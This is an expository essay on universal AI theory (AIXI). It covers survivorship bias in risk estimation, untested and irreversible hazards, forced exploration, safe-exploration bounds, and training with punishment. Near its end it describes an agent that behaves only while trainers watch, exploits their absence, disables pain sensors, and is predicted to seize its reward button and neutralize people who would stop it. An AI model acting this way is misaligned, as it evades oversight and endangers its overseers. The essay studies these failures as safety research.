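Martin and colleagues suggest that the scale effect might be used to stop an agent from improving itself into a superintelligence. If its rewards were negative, the agent would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could. They call the proposal tentative because a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and its designers would have to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself.

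### What surviving teaches

AIMU knows its risks, whereas AIXI has to estimate them from experience. That experience never includes the agent's own death, which biases the estimate downward.

Suppose a robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses. According to the first, each blow to its casing kills it with a probability of 0.2. According to the second, blows never kill. A survived blow was certain under the second hypothesis and had a probability of 0.8 under the first, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.8. After n survived blows, the probability of the first hypothesis is

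$$P(\text{deadly}\mid n\text{ survived}) = \frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n+1}$$

| Blows survived | Probability that blows are deadly | Predicted risk of the next blow | Chance of surviving this many if they are deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

If blows are deadly, the true risk of death from the next one is 0.2 in every row. Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They compared a risky environment with its normalized version, which makes the same relative predictions about percepts but has no missing probability and therefore no death. AIXI's belief in the risky environment, relative to the normalized one, can fall but never rise, because the only evidence favoring the risky environment would be the agent's own death, and the agent cannot update on that.

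In a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death correctly falls toward zero along the history it experiences. But Martin and colleagues proved that the estimate also falls toward zero in a risky environment, whatever the true risk is. Their proof shows that AIXI's predictions converge to those of the normalized twin. The expected sum of squared differences between the two is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. This result relies on the Solomonoff prior, while the result about relative belief holds for other mixtures as long as they include the twin.

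The limit is less important than it seems for a robot under constant heavy risk. A robot that faces a risk of 0.2 at every step survives 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts and has no chance of surviving forever, so the theorem is true but describes a case that never occurs. The harm occurs in the first few steps, because the robot's estimate has already fallen to a fifth of its starting value after ten blows.

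Now suppose the blows also cause partial damage. The robot earned 1 point per step before them, and each one permanently lowered this by 0.05. After ten accidents it earns 0.5 per step, with 1,000 steps left. Someone offers it 80 points up front to take another blow, which would reduce its remaining reward from 500 points to 450 if it survived and to 0 if it didn't. The robot predicts a risk of destruction of about 0.02, so it expects to lose 59 points and accepts. If the true risk is 0.2, it loses 140 points on average.

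Before the first accident, the robot would have refused. It then had 1,000 points ahead of it and predicted a risk of 0.10, so it would have expected to lose 145 points from a blow. From the ten blows, it learned quite accurately how many points it loses when damaged. It also learned that damage is survivable, which did more to change its decision. The decision also changed partly because the robot now had only half as much to lose.

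Survival weakens only hypotheses that gave the robot some chance of dying earlier. Suppose a third hypothesis, that the casing will hold for ten blows and break on the eleventh, starts at 2 percent, and the other two start at 49 percent each. The third hypothesis predicted every survived blow with certainty, so after ten blows it has risen to almost 4 percent. The predicted risk of the next blow is then about 0.05, instead of 0.02 without this hypothesis. If the robot can see a crack growing across its casing, a program may be able to predict the break from the crack without storing the number eleven, which would make the program shorter and give it more weight. Visible damage can therefore offset some of the misleading reassurance of having survived.

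Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some argue that survivors learn nothing from their survival because they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the guns were not loaded. AIXI updates in line with the second view, treating its survival as evidence of safety. Martin and colleagues call the result an observation selection effect, because AIXI sees only the histories in which it stays alive.

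The update is correct in Bayesian terms. If 1,000 robots take ten harmless blows each and another 1,000 take ten deadly ones, all of the first group and about 107 of the second survive, so a survivor who bets that the blows are harmless is right about nine times out of ten. But the designers of one robot may know that its blows are deadly, and it doesn't help them that other robots face harmless ones.

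### Dangers the learner has never tried

AIXI's estimate of the risk of death falls only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. At every step, the agent can stay on the path, which is always safe, or jump, which is always fatal. If AIXI believes from the start that jumping might kill it, and therefore stays on the path, it never gets evidence about jumping. It expects the same percepts on the path whether jumping is fatal or safe, so the odds it assigns to the two possibilities don't change.

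Suppose AIXI initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to jumping being fatal. After a million safe steps on the path, that probability is still 0.3, although AIXI's estimated risk for the next step is practically zero. In the paper's summary, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." This is a case of AIXI's general failure to learn the value of untried actions, noted in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

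Years of safe work near the anvil won't weaken a robot's existing fear of it, but they won't create that fear in a robot that lacks it either. The worst kind of experience is a real risk of death that the robot survives many times by luck, because the more often this happens, the further its behavior departs from that of an agent that knows the risk.

### Ignorance instead of death

All of these results treat missing probability as a chance of dying. Wyeth has since written, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, that he doesn't think anyone has sufficiently justified this interpretation. He gives his reasons in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*.

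His first reason is that percepts can end without anything dying. Programs tend to stop printing after histories that have a short description. The moment of the agent's destruction may have a short description, because it happens only once and is fairly easy to specify. But many other moments also have short descriptions, such as step 1,024, and most of them have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. It may be more natural to say that a model breaks down at those moments.

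His second reason is that AIXI can expect destruction without expecting its percepts to end. It would presumably predict that its actions will have no effect once its motors are gone. Wyeth says when he imagines the world after his own death, he pictures either blackness or events he can watch but not influence. AIXI would probably predict something similar for its percepts, and he finds it hard to call that prediction wrong. This is close to Xia's position. The program that waited for the chip's next percept connects termination with a smashed chip, but the program that read the wire at every tick predicts the same smashed chip and keeps printing.

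In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter therefore develop another reading, in which missing probability stands for ignorance. When a program stops printing, it has stopped making predictions, and the world may go on in any way. In the example with programs A, B and C, the missing 0.1 could belong to any percept. The probability of a reward of 1 then lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and AIXI has a set of possible distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one.

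In the rule that Wyeth and Hutter study, an agent with a credal set values each policy by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows, then picks the policy with the highest value. They calculate this value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst that can follow is an endless series of zeros, so the result equals the value that Martin and colleagues used. On other reward scales, the two values differ.

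| Range of rewards | Value per step after termination, read as death | Value per step after termination, read as ignorance with the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0, the lowest reward | 0, the lowest reward |
| −1 to 0 | 0, the highest reward | −1, the lowest reward |
| 1 to 2 | 0, below the lowest reward | 1, the lowest reward |

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment has the last of these scales. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but the percepts end with a probability of 1/2 each time the agent chooses it. The reward at step t counts for 2 to the power of minus t. On the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth

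$$\sum_{t\ge1} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1$$

and always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1} 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

because the agent reaches its t-th reward with a probability of 2 to the power of minus t. The agent therefore prefers action 1. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can happen after the percepts end is a reward of 1 at every step, which is as good as the safe option. This adds another 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

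Under the worst-case rule, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy equally, so the agent's choices no longer depend on where zero lies. A learner with rewards from −1 to 0 would value termination at −1 and have no reason to seek it. Whatever the reward scale, the law it infers from partial damage would also correctly rank destruction as no better than the worst state it has experienced. But if even the worst possible percepts bring a good reward, as in the perilous environment, the learner may be too willing to risk an end that its designers would consider a disaster.

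The worst-case rule also has a technical advantage: under some conditions on what the agent values, a computer can approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below. This is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to do so. A commenter on his post offered a practical reason. An agent can't steer what it is ignorant of, and outcomes that nobody steers are likely to be worse for it than those it works toward. Wyeth also sketches a possible reason within the universal prior. If a computer can work out which percepts would be worst, a short program can behave normally up to some easily described moment and then print the worst percepts forever. The prior gives that program substantial weight. With suitable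 changes, though, the same argument works for the best percepts.

Another option is to normalize, which shares out the missing probability among the programs that are still printing. Wyeth calls this fairly natural but naive. It could be dangerous in the anvil case. Suppose the most accurate programs, with a total probability of 0.9, all simulate the chip and print nothing while they wait for its next percept. Programs that predict a reward of 1 after the anvil have a probability of 0.08, and programs that predict a blank and a reward of 0 have 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, both the death reading and the worst-case rule value the anvil at 0.08 for the next step, so a robot that can earn 0.5 leaves it alone. Normalization excludes the most accurate programs because they print no next percept. This raises the probability of a reward of 1 to 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, and the robot drops the anvil.

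The ignorance reading also changes what the theorem about survival means. A falling semimeasure loss now shows only that AIXI has moved its weight to programs that keep making predictions, as a good predictor should, rather than that it increasingly believes it is immortal. But the arithmetic of the ten blows stays the same. If the deadly hypothesis is a program that stops printing after one blow in five, AIXI still reduces its probability to 0.10, and the robot still accepts the 80 points under the worst-case rule.

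## Hazards that give no survivable warning

The robot that took ten blows underestimated the danger of the eleventh, but each blow at least reduced its reward. A robot walking toward a cliff loses no reward until it falls. "Some dangers give no experiential warning until it's too late," Rob says in *The Problem with AIXI*. If a hazard never does partial damage, the learner has nothing to extrapolate from, so the reply that it can learn from partial damage may work only in a world where lesser harm comes before lethal harm.

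### Dust, ice, cliffs and rescues

Dust in a robot's cooling fan is a graded hazard because it does survivable, noticeable harm at low doses and kills at high ones. Each gram slows the processor, so the robot sorts fewer boxes, and at five grams the processor burns out. An ungraded hazard does no noticeable harm until it kills. Thin ice is ungraded, although it creaks before it breaks. A cliff edge is also ungraded, and it gives no sign at all. On a mountain rescue, the robot's reward even rises as it nears the edge, because it is getting closer to a climber stranded just below.

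| Hazard | Dose | Reward per step at doses 0 to 4 | Reward at dose 5 if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust in the fan | Grams of dust | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 |
| Thin ice | Steps from the shore | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with creaking from dose 3 | 1 |
| Cliff | Steps toward the edge | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Mountain rescue | Steps toward the climber | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6 |

In every row, a dose of 5 destroys the robot. A learner that extrapolates the trend in its rewards will avoid the fifth gram of dust, predict no harm from the fifth step onto the ice or toward the cliff, and favor the fifth step toward the climber. Experience makes the rescue more dangerous, because each step that earns more reward rules out programs in which approaching the edge lowers reward.

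The creaking helps only if the robot can connect it with breaking. To a learner that has never heard anything creak and then break, it is just a sound that accompanies a reward of 1. If the robot once heard a shelf creak before it collapsed, a program that links creaking to collapse may predict that the ice will give way.

Bensinger varies the cliff example with a robot that rescues mountain climbers. Designers can keep a robot that is curing cancer away from cliffs altogether, but a rescue robot has to work at the edge. He points out that training it to choose exactly the right movements there may be much harder, since a single wrong one can destroy it.

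### Two environments that agree until the jump

No learner can be sure of handling an ungraded hazard well. Suppose a robot has m steps and earns 0.5 for each step it stays on a clifftop. In environment F, jumping is fatal and the reward is 0 from then on. In environment H, jumping earns a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The two environments are otherwise identical.

1. Until the robot jumps, F and H produce the same percepts with the same probabilities.
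2. The robot chooses its actions from its history, so it is just as likely to jump at any given step in F as in H.
3. If it jumps at step t, it loses 0.5(m − t + 1) points in F, compared with never jumping. In H it loses 0.5(t − 1) points, compared with jumping immediately.
4. For every t, the two losses add up to the same number:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m-t+1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)=\tfrac{m}{2}$$

5. The robot's average losses in F and H therefore also add up to m/2, so in at least one of them it loses m/4 or more.

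A robot that never jumps counts as jumping at step m + 1. With 1,000 steps, every possible robot loses at least 250 points on average in one of the two environments. A longer life doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to m. More intelligence doesn't help either, because nothing the robot perceives before the jump indicates which environment it is in.

The argument rules out a guarantee of doing well in both environments, but a learner can still do well in the one it is in. If AIXI gives F more weight than H, it stays on the clifftop, and if cliffs are fatal, it gets as much reward as a robot that knew this from the start. To do well, a learner needs either prior knowledge that favors the right environment or outside help, such as a mentor who knows about cliffs.

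The five steps don't depend on the robot being a Cartesian learner. An agent that fully understood that it was a physical object would also lose m/4 or more in one of the environments. Xia makes a similar point in the dialogue, that really new experiences are tough for any reasoner, and Rob partly agrees. So the cliff is a strong objection to any claim that partial damage will always teach a learner enough, but by itself it doesn't count much against AIXI in particular.

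### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Hutter gives a starker example, HeavenHell, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and in his earlier paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The learner can't stay safe by staying where it is, because its first action, 0 or 1, sends it either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. In one environment 0 leads to heaven, and in the other 1 does. Whichever action a learner picks, it earns nothing in one of the two environments, where a learner that knew the environment would have earned m points.

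He pairs this with an example called OnlyOne, in which one of a large number N of actions earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. An unlucky learner tries N − 1 wrong actions before it finds the right one. Hutter was concerned that N may be so large that the learner never gets through the list. But with 1,000 actions and a million steps, even the unluckiest learner wastes less than 0.1 percent of its time, whereas a learner that takes one wrong action in HeavenHell loses the whole million points.

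The two examples differ in whether the learner can recover. An environment is ergodic if a learner that acts suitably can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "every mistake can be recovered from". They add that much of the research on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) assumes ergodicity and so assumes there is no real danger.

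The assumption makes learning much easier. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considered ergodic environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. He showed that some policies earn an average reward that approaches the best possible as the number of steps grows. One such policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, uses the results to estimate how the environment works, and then follows the best plan it can calculate. In a million steps, it takes 10,000 random actions, or 1 percent. Hutter also proved that a Bayesian learner's average reward approaches the best possible if all its hypotheses are ergodic environments of this kind. But AIXI's hypotheses include environments with traps, and an agent that takes 10,000 random actions within reach of an anvil could easily destroy itself.

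V_V thought Bensinger had conflated two problems: learning in an unknown environment where some mistakes are final, and planning when an action may modify the agent itself. According to V_V, researchers know about final mistakes, and the first AIXI papers mention them, but they avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity. V_V doubted that this problem has a really general solution without supervision or a prior suited to the environment, and considered planning around self-modification less difficult.

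V_V is right that final mistakes are a problem for every learner, as the clifftop example shows. But this problem overlaps with the Cartesian one more than V_V allows. A learner that links its rewards to a breakable machine has reason to think the cliff is fatal, so some self-knowledge can supply part of the prior that V_V says it needs.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter responds to HeavenHell by suggesting a weaker standard, which counts a learner's wrong decisions instead of its lost rewards. The choice of hell then counts as one error rather than m. He thinks we shouldn't blame anyone too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. This is a fair way to compare learners, but a designer with only one robot could still lose it to that one error.

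### Agents that must try everything

Some learners come with a guarantee that they will eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment, whether or not it is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues showed what this guarantee costs. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

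Here V* is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn from step t onward, given the history so far, and V^π is what the agent's own policy would earn. Both values include the discount for later rewards and lie between 0 and 1. As with BayesExp, an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because the comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

Their theorem has two conditions. The agent must be strongly asymptotically optimal, and the true environment must satisfy what they call the No Heaven Assumption, which means that the agent can't approach a state of near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if three things hold:

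- Some situation that a computer program could recognize keeps recurring forever.
- A computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, can bring the event about.
- The plan succeeds with at least some fixed probability ε each time.

If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. This would be a severe loss for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. The theorem applies whether it means, for example, that every later reward is 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts.

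The proof relies on hypothetical rewards. Suppose the agent has tried some risky plan ten times and never tries it again, despite endless opportunities. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly, except that the eleventh try brings maximum reward forever. The agent's history fits this environment too, so the agent would also never make the eleventh try there, and the optimality guarantee would fail. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore make an eleventh try and, by the same argument, keep trying forever. If each try destroys it with a probability of at least 1 percent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 percent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

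The environment with the eleventh try has the same structure as Law 2, under which the agent would gain full vision once the hammer hit its last pixel. An agent can't check every law of this kind and keep its last pixel.

The agent is still in danger under a weaker guarantee, which only requires the average gap between the two values to shrink to zero. Every event still either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time. The agents based on Thompson sampling and BayesExp have this weaker guarantee, while an agent called Inq has the stronger one if it discounts later rewards at a steady rate or in a similar way. All three keep trying everything even if the environment contains a heaven.

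AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. If each reward is worth 0.9 times the one before, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent has reason to explore. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that the action will never earn 1 rises to 102/103. Another try would then have an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent always chooses the certain 0.5 from then on.

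Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in cases like this. The reply that a learner can infer the danger of total destruction from partial damage requires a learner that can stop exploring, because it must be willing to leave that inference untested. People also leave such inferences untested. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

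### Limits on how fast harm can grow

A learner could infer more from partial damage if it knew that harm never grows suddenly. Suppose a robot takes blows of strength 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a full repair after each, and loses 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of its function. Under a linear law, each unit of strength removes 5 percentage points of function. Under a shattering law, the same is true up to strength 4, but any blow of strength 5 or more destroys the robot. Both laws fit the four blows equally well, so only the learner's prior can favor one over the other.

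Now suppose the robot also knows that the loss never rises by more than 10 percentage points per unit of strength. Then a blow of strength s > 4 can cause a loss of at most 20 + 10(s − 4) percent.

| Strength of the blow | Loss under the linear law | Loss under the shattering law | Largest loss the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 30% |
| 8 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
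| 11 | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| 12 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The limit rules out the shattering law, which jumps by 80 points between strengths 4 and 5, and it means that no blow below strength 12 can be lethal. The robot can safely extend this range. If the linear law is correct and the robot tests a blow just below strength 12, it finds a loss of almost 60 percent, and the same calculation raises the lowest possibly lethal strength to almost 16. Further tests raise it to about 18 and then 19. This lowest strength approaches 20, where the linear law predicts total loss, but never passes it.

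Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and the limit, here 10, its Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, relies on one to search for good settings without ever trying an unsafe one. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out the problem, every setting the algorithm tries must score at least h on a safety measure. SafeOpt starts from a set of settings already known to be safe and enlarges it by a rule of this form:

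$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x' : l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\}$$

Here l_t(x) is a cautious estimate of how safe setting x is, d is the distance between two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant. A new setting counts as safe if it would score at least h even with safety falling as fast as L allows. For the robot, the safety score is its remaining function, L is 10, and h is just above 0. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to tuning robots' control settings.

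More recent work makes similar assumptions. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent is given a set of safe starting states and a Lipschitz constant for both its reward function and its safety function, but not the functions themselves. Without the safe starting states, it couldn't certify any state as safe, and nothing would constrain its first action. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a given Lipschitz constant to expand the safe set in stochastic environments and when a robot handles unknown objects.

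*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that, in each new situation, either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive in the most familiar situation and is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance between situations. If L is 2, committing at a distance of 3 from the most familiar situation can't lose more than 6 points. Their cautious algorithm commits only when the situation is familiar enough and it has no evidence that committing is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss per decision, compared with choosing perfectly, shrinks toward zero.

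They also proved that caution has limits. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. With L still at 2, committing might earn 1 point every time or lose 1,999, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. These are the two environments of the clifftop again, and a bound on how fast rewards change doesn't help the agent because every available test is far from anything it knows.

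The larger difficulty for the reply is that the robot can't establish the limit from its four blows. They show how fast the loss grows between strengths 1 and 4, but give no information about what happens between 4 and 5. If the robot concludes from them that the limit is 10 everywhere, it has assumed that the shattering law is false. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* notes that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data than some related bounds, and estimating it this way may be sensible for engineers who know their material.

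Some real hazards also exceed any useful limit on how much the loss can rise per step. A glass lens may survive one knock unharmed and shatter at a slightly harder one. At a cliff, a single step raises the loss from 0 to 100 percent, so a correct limit has to be at least 100 points per step. With that limit, a robot can't certify even one step onto untested ground as safe, so it never moves.

### Predicting a new hazard from the state of the hardware

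Damage doesn't increase gradually as the robot nears the cliff's edge, but it does increase with the height of a fall. Rolling off a curb scratches the robot's casing, and falling off a table breaks its arm. Before it sees a cliff, a robot that has had both accidents knows something about what falls do to it.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia argues that a Solomonoff learner that has met eight deadly things, each of which hurt as it drew near, will predict the ninth pretty well. If the learner can predict what the ninth thing would do to its hardware, that thing doesn't even need to hurt as it approaches. Let H stand for the state of the robot's hardware and x for whatever is about to happen to it. The prediction then has two parts:

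$$H_{t+1}=f(H_t,x_t),\qquad r_t=g(H_t)$$

The function g gives the reward the robot can earn with its hardware in a given state. The robot learns g from its own partial damage, such as the jammed elbow, the clouded lens and the weak arm. The function f describes what an event does to the hardware, and the robot can learn much of it from other objects. If it pushes a crate and a discarded robot arm off the cliff and sees the pieces at the bottom, it can predict what the fall would do to its own arms and camera. It can then use g to predict a very low reward.

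A preference for short programs can lead a learner to model hazards as affecting reward through hardware. Suppose the rule that connects hardware with reward takes 100 bits, and describing what each hazard does to hardware takes another 20. A separate rule that connects one hazard directly with reward takes 50. For ten hazards, the shared structure takes 300 bits and the separate rules take 500. For three hazards, the shared structure takes 160 bits and the separate rules take only 150. So the robot needs a variety of accidents before the shared structure becomes the shorter description, and one kind of damage may not be enough.

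The reply therefore works only if the learner has experienced graded harm from some hazard, though not necessarily from every hazard. An environment in which the cliff leads to heaven still fits everything the robot has perceived, so this doesn't refute the two-environment argument. But describing that environment takes extra code, as Cyan argued, because it requires an exception to physics. The robot then prefers F because it prefers simple laws in general, so it needs less specific prior knowledge than V_V suggested, as long as the world is as regular as the robot assumes.

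Bensinger's objection to this sort of reasoning concerns effects on the mind rather than the body. He says that before taking a new hallucinogen, he could study its effects on people, mice and simulated brains, and apply the results to himself because he thinks he is like them. He says AIXI can make the same predictions about those brains but doesn't think it is like them. AIXI doesn't need to think so to foresee the harm from falling off a cliff, however. It only has to predict that its camera and motors will break as other glass and metal do, and it has learned from experience how much reward it loses when they break. The objection still applies to drugs, radiation and anything else that acts mainly on the processor, unless the learner is a variant such as hardened AIXI, which can learn that physical events change its actions.

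The transfer works only if the new hazard acts through hardware whose condition the learner has already connected with its rewards, and if the learner's model of the hazard is accurate.

The first requirement fails if an essential part has never gone wrong. Suppose the robot's processor sits in a basement and controls the body by radio. The robot has damaged its arms, wheels and lenses many times, but its camera has never shown the basement and the processor has never failed. If a pipe bursts in the basement, the robot will predict no loss of reward, even if it models the flood perfectly, because H doesn't include the processor.

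The second requirement can fail when the hazard is radiation. A cautious robot sends a crate, a lens and an old arm into a contaminated room, and all three come out intact. This makes it more confident that its own body will be safe there, so it enters, and the radiation destroys its chip. Sending in a working chip first would have revealed the danger, but the robot has no reason to do that unless it already suspects that chips are vulnerable.

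Even when both requirements hold, the robot still has to extend g to a body with no working parts, where the odds depend on the prior, as they did for the last pixel. The transfer reduces many questions about cliffs, ice and floods to this one, which helps if the robot answers it correctly. But a short exemption, under which a fully wrecked body earns the highest reward, would apply to all these hazards, so a robot that was wrong about its last pixel would also be wrong about the cliff.

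The mountain rescue also requires much more accurate predictions than a decision to stay away from edges. The robot may know that a fall would destroy it and still misjudge which foothold will hold. Suppose a rescue takes 1,000 steps along the edge. If the robot predicts a risk of 0.01 percent per step, it will expect a 90 percent chance of coming back. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is only 37 percent. Practice on a low wall would help, because the footing is much the same and a slip would only scratch the robot. But there is no guarantee that the robot will get this practice before the rescue.

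## Warnings supplied by designers and by evolution

Designers can build a low wall for a rescue robot to practice on, rather than leaving it to find one by luck. Where a hazard gives no survivable warning, they can add one by damaging the robot a little on purpose, punishing it as it nears an edge, or fitting it with sensors that work like pain. Evolution has given people and animals similar warnings, and both sides of the anvil debate cite them as evidence.

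### Staged damage, punishment and pain

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia's magnet on the fuse is the first step in a long learning phase in a controlled environment. Engineers would work through the rest of the hardware in the same way before releasing AIXI, and Xia expects AIXI to end up with a correct model of its own machine.

Engineers can stage damage that a learner has not met by accident. A robot whose processor sits in a basement and has never failed has no evidence that a burst pipe there is dangerous. Its engineers could show it the basement on camera and wet the radio transmitter, so that half its commands fail to arrive and its reward drops. If they interfered with the chip itself, only a variant like hardened AIXI would learn from it, as Wyeth's theorem showed. In either case the engineers have to stop before the damage is total, so the learner still has to extrapolate from partial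 damage to total destruction.

Xia proposes punishing a learner as it approaches a hazard that does no damage until it kills. Hutter had suggested that a person watch AIXI and press a button to reward good decisions, and a second button could lower the reward as AIXI lifts the anvil. Without punishment, a robot walking toward a cliff earns 1 at every step until it falls. If a trainer takes away another 0.2 for each step toward the edge, the robot earns 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the same gradual decline as with dust in its fan. A learner that extrapolates this trend expects 0 from the next step and stays back.

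Designers can give a robot a pain signal that doesn't depend on a trainer. A commenter on Wyeth's argument for hardened AIXI asked what AIXI had in place of pain, and Wyeth answered that designers would ordinarily lower the reward whenever the robot's body was at risk. The commenter worried that designers would first have to explain to AIXI what its body was. Wyeth replied that they have to specify some source of reward anyway, and that a sensor in the robot can send a pain signal without any definition of the robot. The commenter accepted this because AIXI can receive pain long before it learns what the pain means.

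A heat sensor can lower the reward before a fire does any harm, but a damage sensor doesn't respond to the edge of a cliff. Pain therefore makes graded hazards easier to learn about, but for ungraded ones the learner still needs a trainer or a device built for the particular hazard.

### Three objections to punishment

Rob's first objection is that the trainers teach AIXI what they think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If AIXI meets a threat too exotic for them to notice, it may predict that nobody will press the button, in which case it will have no reason to avoid the threat.

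Whether AIXI learns this lesson depends partly on the trainer's mistakes. Under one possible law, reward drops when the hardware is in danger. Under a second, it drops when the trainer believes the hardware is in danger. The second law might take 40 more bits, because it has to describe what the trainer knows. If the trainer never errs, AIXI favors the first law because it is shorter. If the trainer has punished the robot for three harmless things, the first law needs three exceptions. At 20 bits each, they make it 20 bits longer than the second law, so AIXI favors the second by about a million to one. AIXI would be right to do so, because its punishments do depend on what the trainer believes.

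One commenter asked Bensinger how he had come to suspect that anvils were bad for him, and whether his parents had been perfect programmers. Children learn about danger from adults who are sometimes wrong, but they also learn from pain. A robot has a comparable second source of evidence if it earns reward by working, because losing an arm then reduces its reward whether or not the trainer foresaw the danger. The objection applies fully only if all the robot's reward reflects the trainer's opinion.

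Rob also objects that AIXI would learn to fear small, temporary punishments. Every punishment near the cliff ended when the robot stepped back, so its history fits a short law in which reward depends on distance from the edge. This law predicts full reward for a robot lying 50 meters below the edge, because the robot is far from it.

Xia suggests punishments that grow hyperbolically as the robot nears the edge. If the punishment were 10 points divided by the distance in meters, the robot would lose 1 point at ten meters, 100 points at ten centimeters and infinitely many at the edge. Rob rejects infinite punishments because even a minute chance of one would outweigh everything else AIXI cares about. Xia then proposes a very large but finite punishment. Rob estimates that it might have to equal all the reward AIXI could still earn, which would be about 1,000 points for a robot with 1,000 steps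 left and at most 1 point per step.

A fear that strong would interfere with the robot's work. If each step on a mountain path carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling, a punishment of 1,000 points for falling lowers the expected reward of each step by one point, and a robot that earns 0.5 points per step would refuse to go. Rob adds that the plan relies on a human tricking a superb predictor into expecting a punishment that nobody will deliver.

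As a milder lesson, trainers could paint a line on the floor and keep the reward at 0 for the rest of the day whenever the robot crossed it. This would teach the robot that stepping back doesn't undo every mistake, but the robot would still have seen every punishment end.

The strongest objection is that the punishments may deter AIXI only while the trainers are present. AIXI observes a hand moving toward the button before each punishment, so it gives weight to the correct hypothesis that there would be no punishments without hands. It risks little by testing this. Suppose a path along the cliff edge would give the robot an extra 0.1 points at each of its remaining 1,000 steps. By trying the path once, the robot might lose 0.8 points but could gain about 100. It tries the path during the trainer's lunch break, loses nothing, and keeps using it whenever it is alone, because it had avoided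 the edge only to avoid the trainer's punishment. Rob predicts that AIXI will eventually go further, by seizing the button and neutralizing anyone who might stop it from pressing it.

Pain sensors are more reliable here because they go wherever the robot goes. An automatic device could also measure the distance to the edge and lower the reward, even when no one was watching. AIXI might still learn to disable the sensor or the device, as people numb pain with drugs.

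### Parents and mentors

The specialist who had defended AIXI on the swapped arms was more hopeful about training. He wrote that adults could teach AIXI as they teach children, by giving it very bad rewards, and by deceiving it, whenever it tried to explore something dangerous. Later they might teach it to do some dangerous things safely. He thought this might be easier than parenting, because AIXI, unlike a human teenager, explores no more than is strictly rational. Trainers might need to control AIXI only until it had settled on a view of the world that matched everything it saw, even if other actions would have refuted that view. He admitted that maintaining this control for long periods might be very hard in practice.

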